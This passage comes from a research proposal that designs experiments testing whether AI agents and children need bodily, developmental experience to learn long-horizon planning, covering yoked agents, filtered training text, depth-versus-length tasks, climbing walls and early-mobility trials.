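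The main confound is that equal amounts of data may not be equally informative. An agent might learn more about cause and effect from an hour in a simulated house than from an hour in a file system, so an apparent benefit of a body could come from richer data. Researchers could adjust the two environments until agents learned to predict and control them about equally well, though critics could still dispute the match.

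The following invented scores show the percentage of projects that agents complete in two possible outcomes of a smaller study, with only two ingredients and a floor of 20%.

| Agent | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Watches, no body | 20% | 20% |
| Acts, no body | 40% | 20% |
| Watches, has a body | 40% | 20% |
| Acts, has a body | 60% | 60% |

A main effect is an ingredient's average benefit. In outcome A, acting adds 20 points with or without a body, so its main effect is 20. In outcome B, acting adds nothing without a body and 40 points with one, so its main effect is again 20. The main effect of a body is also 20 in both outcomes.

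An interaction measures how much one ingredient's benefit depends on another. It is 20 − 20 = 0 in outcome A and 40 − 0 = 40 in outcome B, although the main effects are the same in both. The claim that a body is necessary predicts outcome B. Outcome A contradicts that claim, because agents without a body can learn to plan by acting.

In the full study, if embodied developmental learning is necessary, only agents with action, a body and staged growth should score above the floor, with or without text. If other people's bodily experience is enough, human text should be able to replace a body, and a body should help agents with text less than agents without it. If agents learn to plan mainly by practising, acting should help about as much in the file system as in the house.

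Identically trained agents still differ, because their networks start with random values. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the total number of agents has to be roughly

N = 4ᵏ × 7.84 × (σ/δ)²

Here k is the number of ingredients involved in the effect, σ is the standard deviation of scores among identically trained agents, and δ is the size of the effect. If σ is 10 points, detecting a main effect of 10 points requires about 32 agents, or two of each kind. Detecting a 10-point interaction requires about 128 agents if it involves two ingredients and about 512 if it involves three.

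The necessity claim predicts a much larger effect than the claim that a body helps a little, so it takes fewer agents to test. If agents with all three of action, a body and growth score 60% and all other agents score 20%, the three-way interaction is 40 points, and 32 agents are enough.

Even 32 agents would have to be small, because developers are unlikely to train 32 copies of a leading model for one experiment. Small agents might all fail nearly every project, which would make the study uninformative. The researchers should first find a size at which at least one kind of agent can complete the projects.

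### Sharing one stream of experience

The Atari experiments with yoked agents showed that a passive learner can fail with the same data that an active learner uses successfully, but they didn't test long plans. An extension could train three learners on one stream of experience. An actor would control a simulated body in a house. A watcher would receive everything the actor sees and a record of the actor's movements. A reader would receive a written account of the same events, which a simple program would produce from fixed templates. Researchers would then repeat the experiment with the roles exchanged, so that no role always gets the better starting network.

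Before the final test, all three learners get the same short period of practice with the controls of an unfamiliar world. Without it, the watcher and the reader might fail only because they had never chosen an action. The test measures how many long projects each learner can complete in that world.

If agents need their own embodied development, only the actor should plan well. If second-hand experience is enough, the watcher and the reader should plan well too, though the reader may miss things the account leaves out. If the actor does better because it discovers its own mistakes, giving the watcher similar corrections should make it plan as well as the actor. Researchers could test this by having a second watcher predict what various actions would do, then trying those actions in the house and showing it the results. This would separate choosing an action from learning its consequences,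 which the early-experience experiments with language models did not do.

The main confound is that the same data may be more useful to the agent whose choices produced it. If an agent that only watched still planned well, that would therefore be strong evidence that agents don't have to act, but its failure would be only weak evidence that they do.

### Removing bodies or plans from the training text

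Researchers could test how much second-hand experience matters by removing it from a model's training text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) provides a working method, although its purpose was to keep models from learning about biological weapons. Its researchers searched the training documents for blocked terms and passed any matches to a classifier, which judged whether the document was about the unwanted topic. They then trained models from scratch on the original data and on several filtered versions. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours.

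A version for planning would train four models, the first on all the text, the second on text without bodily content, the third on text without plans or accounts of plans, and the fourth on text with an equal amount removed at random. Researchers would measure each model's success at long projects in an invented world and test separately what it still knew about bodies. If models depend on people's bodily experience, removing bodily content should hurt planning more than removing random text does. If they mostly learn plans from writing, removing plans should hurt planning more than removing bodily content does.

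No filter would remove all the unwanted material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites one that removed 98% of it, but only 44% of what the filter removed was unwanted, and it discarded over 8% of the training data. If it discarded exactly 8%, the unwanted material it missed would make up about 0.07% of the original data. In a collection of 500 billion words, that would be roughly 360 million words, more than three times what a child might hear by early adolescence.

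Bodily content would be far harder to identify than weapons biology, because even an invoice mentions a delivery, and people "grasp" ideas and "fall" behind schedule. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted words often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents discards a lot of good text. Filtering single words or parts of words would lose less, but it could miss a sentence about carrying bricks upstairs, which may imply that bricks are heavy without containing the word "heavy".

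A strict filter for bodily content would leave little training text except code, formulas and tables. The main confound is that if the resulting model planned badly, the reason might be that the filter also removed stories about cause and effect, or too much ordinary language. Researchers could reduce this confound by removing a quarter, half and three-quarters of the bodily content and comparing the trend in planning performance with the trend from removing the same amounts of text at random.

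Researchers could also have another language model write new training text that doesn't mention bodies. *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (2024) points out that such methods depend on the model that writes the text. That would be a serious problem here, because that model would itself have learned from text written by people with bodies.

Two newer methods don't rely entirely on filtering. *Beyond Data Filtering* describes gradient routing, which steers what a model learns about a topic into a chosen part of its network that researchers can then remove. A related method worked even when researchers had identified only half of the unwanted examples. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also suppressed medical knowledge during training. Their one-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much medical text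 to relearn the subject as one trained with filtering alone. But suppression could make a planning experiment harder to interpret, because it might damage planning directly.

If the filtered models plan well, a defender of second-hand experience can attribute this to text about bodies that the filter missed, and if they plan badly, a sceptic can attribute it to the loss of other useful text. Further practice in a purely digital world could make the result clearer. If the filtered models came to plan as well as the others but still did badly on the quiz about bodies, it would be difficult to argue that their planning depends on knowledge of bodies.

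### Varying depth and length separately

Most tests of long tasks don't separate how much work a task takes from how much its steps depend on each other. *SGG-ReflAct* (2026) measured this dependence in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, by finding the longest chain of actions whose order can't change. The chain averaged only 3.79 actions, ranging from two for finding and comparing organisms to eight for mixing chemicals.

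*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) separates the amount of work in command-line tasks from the dependence between steps. In the parallel version, a file lists ten independent steps. In the static chain, each of the ten steps needs the answer to the previous one, but the agent can read them all at the start. A control version encrypts each step with the previous answer, so the agent can't read ahead.

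The researchers then limited the number of turns, where a turn is one set of commands and its results. With three turns, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash passed all 12 runs of the parallel and static-chain tasks. No model passed a six-step encrypted task. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed none of the tasks because it worked through the steps one or two turns at a time. The method therefore works only with models that combine commands when they know turns are limited.

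Encrypted steps test whether an agent can work through a chain of dependent steps, but they don't test foresight, because the agent can't plan for a step it can't read. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) uses a task that tests foresight better. Several paths of equal length lead from a starting point, and one ends at the target. The model has to choose the first step, and nothing near the start shows which path is right. With five paths, a model that guesses is right 20% of the time. Longer paths require the model to trace more steps before choosing.

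A suggested test combines these ideas by varying a task's length and depth separately. The agent passes through either one junction or forty, which sets the length, and the paths at each junction have either two steps or ten, which sets the depth. Each junction stays hidden until the agent passes the one before it. The moves have new, invented effects in every run, so the agent can't recall a solution.

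The researchers then forbid written reasoning, notes and code, one at a time. If the model uses written reasoning to search, forbidding it should reduce performance most on long paths. If the model relies on notes to keep its plan coherent, removing them should reduce performance most on long runs, provided that something learned at an early junction matters later. A search program could solve any of the junctions immediately, so forbidding code shows how much of the planning the model can do itself.

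If better accuracy were the whole explanation, an agent's performance at one junction would predict its performance over forty. An agent that chose correctly 98% of the time at each junction would complete about 45% of the forty-junction runs. When models are tested without notes, the main confound is that a model may do badly just because its developers trained it with them, so it should get some practice without them first.

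*CubeBench* (2025) used a comparable approach with the Rubik's Cube, reporting success by solution length and by how much of the cube the agent could see. With full information, GPT-5 was fairly accurate up to four moves, but no model solved a cube that needed eight. Those models are now old, but hiding part of the cube is a useful addition because a builder can't see everything on her site either.

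None of these tests shows how an agent learned to plan. They would be most useful as the final test in the factorial and yoked studies, where researchers know exactly what each agent experienced.

### The climbing wall

For children, the most developed proposal is the interactive climbing wall of Musculus and colleagues. Its holds sense touch and can light up. The researchers minimize cognitive planning by lighting each hold only after the child has touched the previous one. They minimize motor planning by asking children to show a route with a laser pointer or on an app, without climbing it. They can measure how long children pause before starting, how many holds they use and how they move.

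Musculus and some of her co-authors have since built such a test. *Theory-Driven Development of an Embodied-Planning Paradigm* (Musculus, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2025) checks its reliability and validity using data from an experiment with 212 people.

The two kinds of planning are hard to separate completely. In *Embodied planning in climbing* (Luis-del Campo, Morenas Martín et al., 2024), 18 experienced male climbers studied a route before climbing it. They later used 65% of the holds they had looked at and 4% of those they had not. This suggests that they chose holds in advance, but choosing a hold also requires judging whether it is within reach. The researchers acknowledge that experiments can only partly separate planning a route from climbing it.

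The climbing wall would be more informative in a training trial. Researchers could randomly assign eight-year-olds to follow lit holds, plan routes on the app, do both or do neither for several weeks, then test all of them on the Tower of London and a new climbing route. If better motor planning improves cognitive planning, children who only followed the lights should improve on the Tower of London. If the two abilities develop separately, only those who planned routes should improve on it. The main confound is that children might guess which hold will light up next, so the researchers should make the sequence unpredictable.

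Unlike age comparisons, the trial could show whether one kind of practice carries over to the other, but it couldn't show whether movement is necessary for planning.

### Planning tests without hands

Testing planning in treated children with type I SMA requires tasks that don't depend on how well they use their hands. Biagi and colleagues limited their study to toddlers partly because the Bayley scales demand faster and more precise movements at older ages. The manual planning tests that Alford et al. review would have the same problem.

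Alternatively, a child could play the Tower of London by looking at a ball and then at a peg, with a computer moving the ball. Healthy children would play both ways, with their eyes and with their hands, to show whether the eye tracker itself changes the scores. To test longer planning, researchers could give the child a week to prepare a puppet show with an adult who does only what the child asks. They would record the sessions to check that the adult didn't help with the planning.

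If children need to handle objects to learn to plan, those with the least hand control should plan badly even on tests that don't require hands. If handling objects isn't necessary, some of these children should plan well. The missing SMN protein is again the main confound, so poor scores would be ambiguous. But a child who had hardly ever handled anything and still planned well on several occasions would be strong evidence against the claim.

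Group comparisons would take a long time. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation with 80% power requires about 63 children in each group. The Milan hospital found 32 eligible children in seven years, so it would need about 14 years to find enough for one group alone. Biagi and colleagues call for studies across several hospitals. The search for individual successes could start sooner.

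### Early movement and later planning

No experiment has yet shown whether moving independently at an earlier age makes a child better at planning years later. A suggested trial would randomly assign six-month-olds who can't crawl to drive a small vehicle or to ride in one that copies another infant's route. Both groups would see similar things and get the same attention from adults. Researchers would test the children's planning at ages 5, 8 and 15, and later ask them to carry out a project lasting several weeks.

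If early movement facilitates planning, the drivers should plan better at first, and the riders may catch up. If planning depends mainly on brain maturation and schooling, the groups should not differ. But the riders will soon learn to crawl, so either result would be compatible with the view that planning requires movement. Parents are the main confound, since they might encourage a child who has started driving to explore more at home.

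Serino and Ossmy expect changes in everyday play to have small effects and suggest programmes lasting six months to a year. They describe an experiment in which Lobo and Galloway gave two-month-olds three weeks of extra handling and positioning, and the infants were more advanced at crawling and walking at 14 months. Early practice can therefore affect movement for about a year, but any effect on planning at age eight would probably be smaller.

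Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would require 393 children per group. If 30% left the study before age eight, the researchers would have to recruit about 1,120 infants, which would be very expensive. A trial with children who have severe motor disabilities could produce a larger difference in experience, but there are few such children, and it would be wrong to withhold a useful vehicle from half of them. Researchers could instead give some of them vehicles a few months earlier than others.

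### What each view predicts

In the table, R marks a prediction whose failure would refute the view, at least as a main explanation, and A marks one whose failure the view could accommodate. A dash means the view makes no clear prediction.

| View | Factorial training | Filtered text | Yoked agents | Depth and length | Climbing wall | Hand-free tests | Early mobility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
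| An agent needs its own embodied development | Only agents with action, a body and growth beat the floor (R) | No text-only agent plans well (R) | Only the actor plans well (R) | Disembodied agents fail when tasks are deep and long (R) | Climbing practice improves other planning (A) | Children who barely move plan badly (A) | Early movers plan better (A) |
| An agent needs somebody's bodily experience | Agents with neither human text nor a body stay at the floor (R) | Planning worsens as bodily text disappears (A) | Watcher and reader can plan (A) | — | — | — | — |
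| A body helps but isn't necessary | A body raises scores, but other agents also plan (A) | — | Actor does best, but others also plan (A) | — | Climbing practice helps a little (A) | Some children who barely move plan well (A) | Early movers have a lead that may fade (A) |
| Agents learn plans from writing | Human text raises scores most (R) | Planning worsens as accounts of plans disappear (A) | — | New rules lower scores (A) | — | — | — |
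| Agents learn to plan by practising | Acting helps with or without a body (R) | Practice restores planning (A) | Corrections help the watcher catch up (A) | — | — | — | — |
| Written reasoning, notes or software do the planning | — | — | — | Removing them lowers scores (R) | — | — | — |
| Agents just make fewer mistakes | — | — | — | Deep tasks are no harder than shallow ones with as many steps (R) | — | — | — |

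The claim that embodied developmental learning is necessary is the easiest to refute with machines, because one agent that clearly succeeds at long-horizon planning without it would be enough. The view that a body merely helps is much harder to refute, since its supporters can always say the benefit was too small to detect. They should state in advance how large a benefit they expect.

Defenders of necessity could also turn each R in their row into an A by objecting afterwards that the simulated body was too crude or the stages too short. To prevent this, they and their critics would have to agree before training starts on what counts as a body, as development and as a long plan. They could begin with the junction test, which uses existing models, because there is little point in training 32 new agents if the two sides can't agree on which junctions count as deep and long.
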